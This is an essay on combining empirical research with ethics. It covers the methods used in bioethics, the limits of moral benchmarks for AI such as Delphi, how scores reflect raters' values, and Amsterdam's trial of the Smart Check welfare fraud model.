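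How people describe a case can also sway a group. In the Dutch dialogues, most participants opposed letting patients pay for treatment themselves, because it would be unfair to those who could not afford it. But when somebody described a particular patient, several were inclined to make an exception. One man was puzzled to find that he would accept private payment for a four-year-old girl with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. Her case may have made him notice a value he had neglected, or it may have distracted him from people he could not picture, such as a child with the same illness and poorer parents. A moderator could explore this by describing the poorer child in equal detail and asking him again.

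### An ethicist in the development team

An ethicist could have raised the problem before the note-taker was used with any patient. *Embedded ethics* (2022) proposes making ethics part of medical AI development from start to finish, through regular exchanges between ethicists and technical staff. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (2024) describes how trained ethicists or social scientists join the team's regular meetings and, where possible, work in the same place. They move back and forth between the ethical literature and particular design problems, and help the team deal with concerns as they come up.

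Suppose an embedded ethicist works for the company that makes the note-taker. Testers complain that the program misses the start of conversations, and an engineer suggests that it should begin recording as soon as the doctor opens the patient's file. The ethicist asks what the patient knows at that moment. After some argument, the team designs a screen where the doctor must confirm that the patient has agreed before recording starts.

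This could prevent many early recordings in every hospital that buys the program, which neither the researcher nor the dialogue could do. But a hurried doctor can still tap the screen without asking anyone, and the ethicist, who spends her days with engineers, may never meet a patient like Mrs Reid. She may also be unable to require changes. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed at technology companies seldom had that authority, and an ethicist who depends on the team's goodwill may find it hard to suggest abandoning the product.

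| | Reflective equilibrium | Stakeholder dialogue | Embedded ethicist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who concludes | The researcher | Participants and researcher together | The development team, with the ethicist's advice |
| Result in the invented case | A fuller principle of consent | A routine for one hospital | A confirmation screen in the product |
| Main reason to accept it | It coheres with other well-considered beliefs | People affected by it agreed | The team examined the problem while it could still change the design |
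| What it may miss | Experiences the researcher never heard about | People who were not invited | What doctors do once they have the product |

The hospital could adopt all three results, since they mostly deal with different parts of the problem. The results conflict on whether to record first and delete later. The researcher rejects this approach, the dialogue group could not agree on it, and the company could easily build it. To settle the matter, the hospital would have to decide for itself whether a coherent argument or the agreement of those affected should count for more, because none of the methods resolves that question.

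### Locator devices for people with dementia

Howes, Denier and colleagues (2026) combined several of these methods in *Guiding the Ethics of Locator Devices in Dementia Care*. They developed an ethical framework for watches, bracelets and similar devices that let carers find a person with dementia who has wandered off. Some devices also raise an alarm when the wearer leaves a set area. The devices need not contain AI, but they raise the same kind of question about monitoring people who may not be able to consent.

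The researchers collected 64 papers: 27 empirical studies, 18 ethical analyses and 19 on how to develop the devices. They sorted the papers' arguments and findings into themes and merged the themes into one list of ethical insights. They turned the insights into a draft set of questions through repeated team discussions. Finally, they asked 17 people to criticise the draft, then revised it.

In an earlier interview study, Howes and colleagues had learned that developers deal with ethical problems largely by talking to users, experts and colleagues, so they wrote the framework as open questions for discussion instead of rules. Other research had shown that a device intended to give someone more freedom may fail to do so because carers go on restricting where the person can walk. The person then has the burden of wearing the device while the carers get the benefit. The framework's early questions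 for carers therefore cover what benefits they want for the person with dementia, what they want for themselves, and which should come first.

Users and developers have separate questions to consider. If someone who can no longer decide whether to wear a tracking device refuses it, carers should consider whether the person objects to being tracked or only to having something on their wrist. Developers should ask how somebody could misuse the device to restrain or control the wearer, and what would happen to users if the company closed.

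The framework also contains moral premises that did not come from the interviews alone. Howes and colleagues hold that a locator device is justified only if its benefits are in proportion to its harms and it restricts the wearer as little as possible. They also require any discussion of the questions to include as many of the people concerned as possible, rest on reasonable evidence and arguments, be transparent, allow for later revision, and have procedures to enforce these conditions.

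The team's own consultation fell short of the first condition. Only two of the 17 people were developers, and none had dementia. Howes and colleagues attribute this omission to lack of time, expected difficulties with recruitment and a mostly written process. These reasons are understandable, but companies have them too, and the framework still asks developers how they will include people with dementia of varying abilities. Some of the reviewed studies covered the views of people with dementia, which may have influenced the draft indirectly, but the consultation gave no one with dementia the chance to object to a question about their own life.

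Because the framework consists of questions, two families could work through all of them and make opposite decisions about the same bracelet. Howes and colleagues accept this and say the framework cannot give definitive answers. They documented the groundwork carefully, but acknowledge that researchers who integrate data and ethical analysis must at some point take a step that no method can fully prescribe.

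### What researchers do in practice

Other researchers also have trouble combining empirical findings with ethical analysis. Wangmo and Provoost (2017), in *The use of empirical research in bioethics*, surveyed people at bioethics centres in 12 European countries, and 200 of the 469 they contacted completed the questionnaire. Of the 175 who had used empirical methods, 62 (about 35%) had tried to integrate their findings with ethical analysis. About 60% planned to do so in their current project. Most of the 200 thought empirical research was valuable for ethical analysis, but only 57 thought there were clear methods for integrating the two. Those who had tried integrating them were no more likely to think so than those who had not.

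The share who actually integrated anything may be lower than 35%. When Wangmo and Provoost asked which methods people had used, 13 named reflective equilibrium or something similar and six named a dialogical method. Others named thematic analysis or content analysis, which are ways of sorting data and weren't designed to produce moral conclusions. The gap between 35% and 60% might mean that integration was becoming more popular, or that researchers often plan it but don't get that far. One survey isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

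In the 26 interviews that Wangmo and colleagues later conducted, even people with experience of integration described it vaguely. One called it "kind of the reflective equilibrium thing", and another spoke of using "a bit of" the method. One compared integration to a "magic box" where researchers put data in and take conclusions out, and suspected that they would always tend to justify those conclusions afterwards. Several defended the vagueness because they thought that integration requires creativity and that a recipe would restrict it.

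They have a point, since philosophers can't usually explain how they thought of an argument either, and readers can still judge it. A reason that occurs to someone late may still be a good one, but a researcher who already likes a conclusion may stop looking for reasons against it. Wangmo and colleagues therefore accept that integration will never follow an exact procedure, but want researchers to understand and explain the theory behind what they do. One could also measure how much the conclusion depends on the researcher by giving ten ethicists the same notes on 40 hospital visits, having them work separately, and comparing their conclusions.

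### Standards and their critics

*Standards of practice in empirical bioethics research* (Ives, Dunn and colleagues, 2018) presents 15 standards adopted by 16 academics from five European countries, who met for two and a half days in 2015 and later voted online. Each standard needed the support of at least 13 of them. Three of the standards concern integration. Researchers should make clear how they think facts and norms are related. They should explain and justify their method, including what they combined with what, how they did it and who took part. They should also carry out and report the analysis openly, consistently and rigorously.

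By these standards, the locator-device project does well at reporting what the team combined and who took part. It does less well at explaining how the team combined its material, because the team reports that it discussed its drafts until it agreed, but not which arguments prevailed.

The group argued longest about the moral side of the work. The original wording required an explicit and robust ethical argument, meaning an attempt to convince somebody of a position by giving reasons. Twelve people voted for it, one fewer than needed. The organisers changed "argument" to "normative analysis", which also included breaking down a complex moral issue to understand it better, and thirteen people accepted the new wording. Under this wording, Pols's account of four ways to understand a patient's refusal to wash could count as normative analysis even if she had not preferred one of them. Some members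 thought that nothing is normative unless it includes a claim about what people should do.

Carter (2018), in *Debating diversity*, argues that high agreement in the votes sometimes concealed heated disputes. She also objects to the idea of integration because it assumes that the factual and the normative start out separate, whereas she thinks they are always entangled. The organisers had asked participants to accept a definition containing this idea before the meeting began. The standards also exclude research that only describes how moral problems arise in practice, and she thinks this leaves out much useful work. Cribb (2018), in *Let's talk about standards*, is more sympathetic but doubts that people will apply the standards consistently, because the group understood "integration" in such different ways. He also finds it unclear whether the standards apply to a single article, a project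 or a whole research programme.

Four of the organisers replied in *Setting standards for empirical bioethics research* (Dunn, Ives and colleagues, 2018) that the participants had debated the idea of integration at length and chosen to keep it. Researchers who think that facts and values are inseparable can meet the standards by explaining why they have no need to integrate them. This is generous, but it also supports Cribb's worry, because a researcher can then satisfy a standard on integration without doing any.

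Dunn and colleagues also answer Carter's complaint about descriptive work. They say that the first three standards define empirical bioethics, and that research outside the definition may be just as good. But Ives and colleagues had hoped that funders and journals would use the standards to assess quality. If they do, a researcher who only describes moral practice may find it harder to get funding or publish, however good her work is.

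## What tests of an AI system's values leave out

Developers checking whether a new model makes good moral judgements rarely have time for fieldwork or a stakeholder dialogue. Huang and colleagues looked for values in Claude's real conversations, but most researchers use a moral benchmark, which scores a model's answers to a fixed set of moral questions against reference answers.

### How researchers make a moral benchmark

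Researchers usually go through four steps:

1. They write or collect scenarios. According to *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), some start from moral theories such as utilitarianism, and others take everyday conflicts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.
2. They ask people, often crowdworkers, to label each scenario, for example as "acceptable" or "not acceptable".
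3. They combine the labels into one reference answer, often by majority vote.
4. They give the scenarios to a model and count how often it chooses the reference answer.

The third step discards information. Suppose a night carer in a nursing home props open the door of a resident who has fallen before, so that she can hear him get up. A hundred people judge what she did:

| Raters | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
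|---|---|---|
| Have worked in a nursing home | 2 | 28 |
| Have not | 58 | 12 |
| All | 60 | 40 |

The reference answer is "acceptable", so a model that gives it gets full marks even though 28 of the 30 people who know the setting disagree. Those 28 may have seen residents get up and fall after light and noise from the corridor woke them, but a model that agrees with them scores zero. If raters split 60 to 40 on every question, a model that always followed the majority would score 100%, though a rater picked at random would agree with it only 60% of the time.

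The carers could be wrong. Perhaps they dislike open doors because residents then call out to them more often. But their answers give a researcher a reason to investigate, which the reference answer alone would not.

With few raters, the answer also depends on who happens to be chosen. If researchers drew three people at random from these hundred, the majority would say "acceptable" about 65% of the time and "not acceptable" about 35%.

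Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that majority answers can contradict one another. Suppose three raters consider whether a home may install a motion sensor in a resident's bedroom. They all accept that it may do so only if the sensor prevents falls and that benefit justifies the monitoring.

| Rater | Does it prevent falls? | Would that justify monitoring? | May the home install it? |
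|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but a model would have to contradict itself to match the majority on all three questions.

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, and 66 used a fixed set of cases. Only 14 used real-life cases. About half asked the models for reasons, and three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

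They object most to what they call moral packaging. Almost every test gives the model a short description in which somebody has already picked out the morally relevant facts. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the rest. Picking out those facts can take a lot of work. In her washing study, Pols had to watch nurses for some time to learn what was at stake when a patient refused to wash, whereas a benchmark question would state it in a sentence.

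### The Delphi experiment

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a program called Delphi online and described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Visitors described a situation, and Delphi replied with a short verdict such as "it's rude". The researchers had trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*). On examples outside its training data, Delphi matched the raters' labels 92.8% of the time.

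The public soon found Delphi's weaknesses. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay but spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts out of it, and the website carried a disclaimer within days.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) criticises both the data and the idea behind Delphi. Some of Delphi's judgements were not about morality. For example, its answer that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad" is health advice. Where the source datasets described their raters, most were white and North American. To check the answers Delphi composed, its developers had three crowdworkers assess each one and took the majority view.

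Talat and colleagues object mainly to averaging people's moral judgements. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average of many guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the truth. Anyone could confirm this by weighing the ox, but there is no such check on an average of moral opinions. In some parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views of Roma, and a model trained on the judgements of people there could learn the prejudice. Talat and colleagues add that societies improve their moral views through debate, and people cannot debate with an average that no particular person holds or is responsible for.

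The Delphi team described the system as a model of descriptive ethics. Talat and colleagues reply that a program that judges new situations makes normative claims, whatever its developers call it. They are right about the website, where Delphi's answers simply called things wrong. But a version of Delphi that answered "Most of our raters would call this wrong" would have been descriptive, because that is a factual prediction.

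Jiang and colleagues defend learning from examples partly because it leaves less room for researchers' own values than choosing principles does, but they accept that raters share prejudices. To look for these prejudices in Delphi, they combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people into 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often when they concerned people's wealth or class. When they added the word "should", the rate fell to 0.2%, so the original answers may often have described the world as it is rather than denied that people ought to have the right.

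The researchers could find this bias only by using a standard that did not come from their raters. They acknowledge that such a standard is needed, and say that Delphi completes only the half of reflective equilibrium that starts from people's judgements.

Jiang and colleagues are less careful when they compare Delphi with other models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, matched the raters' labels 79.5% of the time, and they treat such results as evidence that language models have a limited moral sense. But GPT-4's lower score could also reflect disagreement with American crowdworkers, sometimes for good reasons.

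### Whose values the score measures

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI system is. The core of their argument is:

1. A benchmark score measures how closely a model's answers match the reference answers.
2. It measures how ethical the model is only if the reference answers are morally correct.
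3. The reference answers record the opinions of a particular group of people.
4. So the score measures how far the model agrees with that group.

They apply this to the Moral Machine website. A carmaker whose system matched most visitors' choices could advertise it as more ethical than a competitor's, but the match would show only that the system agreed with those visitors. Dilemmas also make poor test questions because philosophers design them to bring out conflicts between moral theories, not to have a right answer.

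LaCroix and Luccioni argue that the claim that most people are usually right about everyday cases presupposes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. Philosophers disagree about realism, so AI researchers cannot take it for granted. Even if realism is true, a system will meet rare situations that no dataset contains, and an ethical mistake in one of them can do serious harm.

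Moral benchmarks can still be useful despite these arguments. Driving tests have the same problem with rare situations, but an examiner still learns something from watching a learner on a few roads. Snoswell and colleagues reject moral ground truth in general but make an exception for extreme cases. If a model approves of poisoning a colleague as a joke, its developers have found a serious fault, whichever theory of ethics is true. A benchmark can therefore expose a bad model, but it is much less useful for ranking two decent ones, because they will differ mainly on questions that reasonable people dispute.

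LaCroix and Luccioni propose that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, and state which values they mean and whose they are. Delphi's result would then be described as agreement with mostly white, educated American crowdworkers on 92.8% of short descriptions. A hospital in India could see that this result might not apply to its patients. Delphi called eating with the left hand in India normal, although people there consider it unclean and offensive.

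Naming the group whose values a score reflects makes the score less misleading, but it does not show that a system ought to share those values. LaCroix and Luccioni recognise that choosing the right values is a separate and difficult task, and they think AI researchers neglect it in favour of technical work.

### Benchmarks that keep disagreement

Some researchers now preserve disagreement among raters. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), raters judge a scenario and choose one or more moral principles behind their judgement. The study uses the majority's verdict as a point of comparison, "not as moral ground truth", and keeps the full range of reasons. Researchers can then identify a model that reaches the popular verdict for reasons few people share. In the nursing-home case, a model might call the open door acceptable because it saves the carer a walk, when most raters were thinking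 of the resident's safety. The scenarios are all in English, so researchers can learn little from the results about differences between cultures.

*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) uses statistics to model disagreement in more than 250,000 labels on over 100,000 texts. It separates real disagreement between people from uncertainty about how well a model performs in different areas. The AI models did about as well as the best human raters. They missed fewer moral values but more often detected values that were not there. The study tests whether a model can recognise moral values in a text, and a model that does this well could still give bad advice.

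Scoring changes when the split in people's opinions counts towards the score. Suppose each model estimates what share of people would find the open door acceptable, where the true figure is 60%, and loses one point for every percentage point of error.

| Model's estimate | Majority scoring | Scoring against the split |
|---|---|---|
| 100% acceptable | 100 | 60 |
| 60% acceptable | 100 | 100 |
| 45% acceptable | 0 | 85 |

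The last model is on the wrong side of the majority but has a far better idea of what people think than the first.

This scoring still counts every rater equally, so it would not reveal that most of the 40 had worked in nursing homes. Researchers would have to record who the raters were and ask for their reasons. Some splits are also not worth reproducing. If 40% of raters thought that a landlord may turn away Roma tenants, a model should be able to report that figure, but it should not base its advice to landlords on it.

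Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable in the way people in a diverse society expect each other to be. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should justify them well and treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. They also want to test whether a model's stated reasons actually produced its verdict, which none of the 69 papers did. Someone would still have to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and deciding by majority vote would bring back the original problem.

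### Thick evaluations of images

Raters who can only choose between labels cannot say that the question is badly put. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) let participants decide what to evaluate. They take the word "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink covers only the eyelid closing, while a thick one includes what the wink meant, for example that somebody was sharing a joke.

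The researchers studied how 37 people in South Asia (11 in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India) judged AI-generated images of their own cultures. Local partners recruited people who differed in ways that mattered in each country, such as religion. Participants first wrote prompts, such as one for a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. They then commented on the images individually and discussed them in workshops of about four hours. The researchers deliberately did not define what made a representation "good".

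Participants judged the images in five ways:

| Dimension | What it concerns | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Whether a real object looks right | A model could not draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower |
| Missingness | Whether something expected is absent | Images of Sri Lanka, an island, had no beaches |
| Specificity | Whether details fit this particular group | Clothes in a Pakistani scene looked more Arab |
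| Coherence | Whether the elements belong together | Women wore jewellery at a press club where women go to protest |
| Connotation | What the image suggests about people | All the men in images of Pakistan had beards |

An ordinary benchmark could check a picture of the Lotus Tower, since there is only one and its shape is known. A picture of the press club is harder to check, because every object in it might be drawn correctly and an outsider would probably give it a high score.

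The discussions also produced ideas that separate ratings could not have produced. In Pakistan, one participant wanted images of women to show traditional clothes, arguing that only a small minority dressed otherwise. Another replied that one image in four could show a woman from "a modern society". This proposal was about the whole set of images, so someone rating them one at a time could not have made it. Participants in the same workshop also debated whether to show stray cats and electricity poles. One man said that ambassadors would want them removed, but "we" would want to keep them.

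Some participants could not explain what was wrong with an image except to say that there was "a vibe". This resembles the problem of articulation that Pols describes. Group discussion may help people find the words, but it may also lead them to adopt the words of whoever speaks first. The individual task gave the researchers a record of what each person thought before the discussion.

Qadri and colleagues do not claim that their results apply elsewhere, and they leave open how developers should use such findings. It is harder to say what to change when a picture makes a country look fifty years out of date, and some people there like it, than when a picture shows a tower with the wrong shape.

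### Deciding what to measure

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, want to keep numbers but make the choices behind them open to challenge. Social scientists have long measured disputed concepts such as democracy, and Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework from political science with four levels. Their main example is measuring how much an AI system demeans social groups:

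1. The background concept is everything people might mean by demeaning text.
2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition. Researchers might choose three groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and list patterns to look for, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease.
3. The measurement instruments are the means of finding these patterns, such as instructions for raters and a rule for adding up what they find.
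4. The measurements are the results. An answer with two comparisons to animals and one to a disease would score three.

AI researchers often go straight from the first level to the third. Wallach and colleagues mention two well-known stereotype benchmarks for which crowdworkers received only a general definition. The workers might have disagreed about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, so it is unclear what the scores measure.

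People who cannot read the software can still object to a written definition. People with disabilities might point out that the list of patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational", which a program that looked for hostile words would count as praise. In the nursing-home example, researchers would have to say whether "acceptable" meant safe, lawful or respectful before they asked anyone to rate the open door. Carers could then tell them that a choice can be one of these without being the others.

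Wallach and colleagues also list ways to check whether a measurement is valid. Researchers can compare it with other measures of the same thing, test whether it predicts what it should, and look at the consequences of using it. For example, if a company blocked every answer with a high score for demeaning text, it might refuse to help a disabled woman write about insults she had received.

The framework has no rule for choosing whose definition to use when people disagree. Qadri and colleagues also doubt that numbers can capture some of what their participants cared about. But Wallach and colleagues also allow qualitative methods, and a workshop like those in South Asia would be a good way to write the definition at the second level.

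### In defence of benchmarks

Benchmarks are cheap to run, repeatable and comparable across models. The South Asian workshops took about 148 hours of participants' time, not counting recruitment, translation and analysis. A company that releases several models a year could not easily repeat them for each one, and different participants might say different things. By contrast, after Jiang and colleagues retrained Delphi on extra judgements about social justice, they tested the new version on the same 8,094 statements. Its rate of disagreement had fallen from 1.3% to 0.7%. Without a fixed test, they would have struggled to tell whether the retraining had worked.

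Wallach and colleagues have often heard that current tests "kind of work and everyone uses them". They reply that this is no longer good enough when companies are deploying AI systems so widely. That is a reason to improve benchmarks and add other methods, but not to abandon benchmarks, because a fixed test is well suited to checking that a new model has not become worse in a known respect.

When a test is reused, developers may train a model on data that includes its questions, which will raise the model's score whether or not its judgement has improved. Snoswell and colleagues see this risk in the fixed datasets that dominate the field. They also hope that developers will use better tests to train models, since it is easier to recognise good moral reasoning than to produce it. Any flaw in the test would then affect the model's behaviour as well as its score. For example, if the reference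 answers had ignored the carers, the model would learn to ignore them too.

### When users prefer an explanation that hides the problem

In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, John-Mathews (2021) warns against relying on what users say they like, which developers might use instead of reference answers. Interpretability research tries to make AI decisions understandable, and many researchers in the field now choose between explanations by testing them on users.

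He asked 800 people to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a bank loan. For half of them, the algorithm used the applicant's sex, and the case came from a real dataset in which a woman would have got the loan if she had been a man. Participants received one of four kinds of explanation:

- no explanation at all;
- a table of points, which gave women slightly fewer than men;
- a chart of how much each factor, including sex, had influenced the decision;
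- a counterfactual explanation, which told applicants what they could change to get a loan, such as repaying it within 12 months.

When the decision was sexist, 55% of people who got no explanation criticised it, as did 55% of those who saw the chart and 51% of those who saw the table. Only 38% of those who got the counterfactual explanation criticised it, almost the same as the 39% who criticised the decision when it was not sexist. A bank that wanted fewer complaints would choose the counterfactual explanation, which never mentions sex, even if the bank did not intend to hide anything.

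The experiment is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. John-Mathews compared three kinds of explanation with no explanation on four measures, and only one of the twelve differences was statistically significant, which could easily happen by chance. The points table was also a poor example of sexism. Women got two points fewer than men, but the applicant was nine points short, so by those figures a man would have been refused too. Still, the danger does not depend on the exact percentages, because an explanation that lists only what applicants can change will leave out their sex, and few people will object to discrimination they have not been told about.

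Among participants who saw the table or the chart, those with higher education criticised the sexist decision more often than the fair one (62% against 46%). Among those without it, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. A bank that tested explanations mainly on graduates could therefore overestimate how many customers would notice a problem.

John-Mathews describes two options. Regulators could define what an explanation must reveal and have auditors check it, whatever users think of it. Or developers could show users a decision they know to be discriminatory and measure whether people of different backgrounds notice. The counterfactual explanation would fail this second test. But developers can test only for the kinds of wrong they have already thought of, and a test with imaginary loans cannot show what refused applicants go through or whether anyone at the bank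 listens when they complain.

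## Evaluating AI systems where they are used

To find out what refused applicants go through, a researcher has to follow real applications through a real bank. The same goes for a welfare office or a clinic. Nobody has a standard procedure for evaluating AI systems in this way, but Pols's fieldwork, the study of Sepsis Watch and Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviews suggest five steps:

1. Study the practice before the tool arrives. Otherwise nobody can tell later what the tool changed.
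2. Record which goods people pursue and where these conflict. This includes the patients or applicants as well as the staff.
3. Observe the tool in use, especially when it fails or when someone disagrees with it.
4. Trace who does extra work because of the tool and who loses a say.
5. Let the findings change the criteria of success.

The last step makes this more than a usability study. Suppose a welfare office buys a program to find incorrect applications and plans to judge it by how many it finds. A researcher learns that applicants can cope with extra questions but not with a payment that comes three weeks late. The office could then also judge the program by how many days it delays payments, though it would still have to decide how many incorrect payments to accept to avoid a delay.

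A company whose program missed the accuracy target could abuse this step by announcing that staff had turned out to value something else. Evaluators should therefore publish the original criteria, and the results on them, next to the new criteria.

### A fraud check designed to be fair

Few organisations have tried as hard as Amsterdam to build an ethical AI system. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what happened to Smart Check, the city's model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. It was a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

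The city had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to help look for childcare benefit fraud and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city who used to investigate fraud himself, said that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people". In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first review. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. It also projected that the model would keep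 up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The developers followed most of the advice that AI ethicists give. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that shows how each factor affects a score. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check, the city also assessed the effects on data protection and human rights and trained staff not to trust the model too much. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the application.

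The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so its training data reflected earlier employees' ideas of what was suspicious. The city admitted that the labels in this data were open to subjective interpretation. A researcher following the five steps would have started by sitting with caseworkers and asking why a particular application bothered them. If one caseworker distrusted people who had moved house often and another did not, the city would have learned that its training data contained a disagreement about what counts as suspicious.

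### Fair by which measure?

To test the model for bias, the city had to say what bias was. Lighthouse Reports explains four common measures and gives results for the first version of the model, comparing applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
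| False discovery rate | What share of those flags are wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does the model wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of people with nothing to investigate does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged people without Dutch nationality on three of the measures, but Dutch nationals on the false discovery rate, because a larger share of its flags on them were wrong.

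The city chose the false positive share, reasoning that needless investigations harm people and that each group should bear an equal share of that harm. This is a good argument, but there is also one for the false discovery rate. If a flag on a Dutch applicant is more likely to be mistaken than a flag on anyone else, investigators who treat all flags alike are not treating people equally.

The city could not simply satisfy both. Suppose the model flags 30 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another, and wrongly flags 10 people in each. The false positive share is 10% in both groups, but a flag is wrong a third of the time in the first group and half the time in the second. In general, if the groups differ in how many applications need investigation, a model that makes mistakes cannot be equal by every measure.

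### Before and after the correction

In May 2022 the city's analysts reported the first results, which covered applications from roughly the previous year. Investigators had re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm.

| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
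| Caseworkers | More likely to wrongly flag Dutch people | More likely to wrongly flag women |
| First model | About 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch people | 14% more likely to wrongly flag men |
| Corrected model, in tests | About equal | Bias against men remained |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | More likely to wrongly flag Dutch people | 22% more likely to wrongly flag women |

The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. The developers corrected this by reweighting, or changing how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones among the cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among the cases that had not. This weakened the link the model had learned between a non-Western nationality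 and a suspicious application.

They corrected for nationality only. By one measure, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model might still discriminate against women with a migration background, since equal averages for migrants as a group can hide unequal treatment of some of them.

According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, city officials were so confident in the design at this point that they disclosed everything the journalists requested. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

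### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The bias came back in the opposite direction. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations mostly increased, and the chance that one would find something hardly changed.

The extra investigations probably arose because the training data differed from caseworkers' ordinary work. More than half of the past cases in the data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore scored ordinary applicants too high, and the city could have fixed this by raising the score at which it flagged someone.

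The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, or about 22% more women than men. A gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. The real numbers of men and women may have been different, so this only shows that a pilot of this size can be too small to rule out chance.

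Accounts of the pilot also conflict. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports has published its data, which makes its account easier to check. But the city ran the journalists' tests on its own computers for privacy reasons, and it could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

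Comparing the model's screening with a human's screening of the same applications would have helped. The joint investigation mentions a human reviewing the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports states in its methodology that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not make this comparison. The Algorithm Register describes an employee checking the model's label, but an employee who has already seen the label may be influenced by it and is no substitute for one who judges the application without it.

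In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, would have liked about another year to improve the model, but he accepted that the city could not rule out that it was discriminating.

### What the Participation Council disputed

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had advised the city to end the experiment long before, in March 2022. It wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. City employees had first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021, and two more meetings followed before it gave this advice.

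The council objected that it was discriminatory to treat variables such as a person's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud. It also thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. And it worried that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

Better measurements could have answered part of this. The developers removed age and some other variables in response, and could then test whether the model still treated older people differently. But the council sent its letter two months before the city had any results on bias, so its case did not depend on them. Using a model with equal error rates would still have meant searching thousands of people's data to find a few incorrect applications. Error rates cannot settle whether that is proportionate,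 because the answer depends on how one weighs privacy and trust against correct payments.

Some members also thought the city was working on the wrong problem. Anke van der Vliet, who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, and other advocates worried more that benefits had not kept up with the cost of living, that recipients had to document every change in their lives, and that the city distrusted them. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A developer who had asked recipients in 2019 what would help them might have built that algorithm instead.

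De Koning thought the council would never have approved Smart Check because the group had "too much emotion" and feared another scandal. He may have been right about the vote, but fear of a system like the one that ruined thousands of families is evidence of what people have at stake. The council did not speak for everyone, however. Taxpayers have an interest in correct payments, and so do recipients who would otherwise have to pay money back. The council's opposition supports the conclusion that the city ought to have stopped only with a further premise, for instance that a city needs a strong reason to test a system on vulnerable people over their representatives' objections.

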